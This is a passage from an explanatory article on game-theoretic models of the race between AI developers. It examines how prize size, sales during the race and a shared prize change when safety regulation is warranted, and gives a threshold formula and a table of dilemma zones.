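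A regulator could avoid this difficulty by comparing the final prize with the total customers spend in the time a safe developer needs to finish. In the example, the prize equals about 27% of that spending in a race of 9,400 rounds and about 13% in a race of 18,800. If the prize is worth more than 27%, the advice is to require safety, however long a round lasts. The exact percentages depend on the other values in the example.

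In the network simulations, the prize is either 25 times those sales or a quarter of one per cent of them. AI companies already sell products while they compete to build better ones, so the real ratio could easily lie between these extremes, and nobody has simulated the race on a network with a ratio in that range. Companies may also disagree about what winning is worth, and one that wants to avoid regulation has an incentive to describe its race as a marathon.

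### Races with more than one winner

All these calculations assume that the winner takes the whole prize. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues, including two of the modellers behind the network study, criticise existing models for concentrating on such races. They point out that free and commercial AI models can coexist, serving different customers at different prices. Competing laboratories may also cooperate, for instance by sharing safety tests or looking for weaknesses in one another's systems.

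A small change to the short race shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the faster developer gets a share w of the prize and the slower one gets the rest when it finishes its own W steps. The level of risk above which safety is best for all remains 1 − 1/s, because developers with the same strategy still split the prize equally. But AS is now risk-dominant when

p_r > 1 − (3 − 2w) / (s·(1 + 2w)).

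With s = 1.5, the dilemma zone shrinks as the division becomes more equal:

| Winner's share of the prize | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| 75% | 0.33 to 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| 50% | None |

If coming second in an AI market can still be profitable, the simulations overstate the need for regulation in short races, regardless of the network's structure.

Han and colleagues ask when profit-sharing schemes, such as the proposed Windfall Clause for extraordinary AI profits, would reduce the pressure to race. In the model, this depends on who receives the money. Giving part of the prize to the slower developer shrinks the dilemma zone, as the table shows. Giving it to the public reduces the prize for all developers but leaves both thresholds unchanged, unless the prize becomes so small that sales during the race matter too. The public might have good reasons to want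 the money, but in a short race such a scheme would do little to make developers more careful.

Han and colleagues also criticise existing models for leaving out users and the wider social setting. Customers in the race game only refuse a product for one round after an exposure. In reality, a hospital that hears of a serious failure may stop buying AI systems for years, even from careful suppliers. Han and colleagues want future models to show when trust among users slows a risky race, when it speeds one up, and how a public scandal changes what developers stand to gain.
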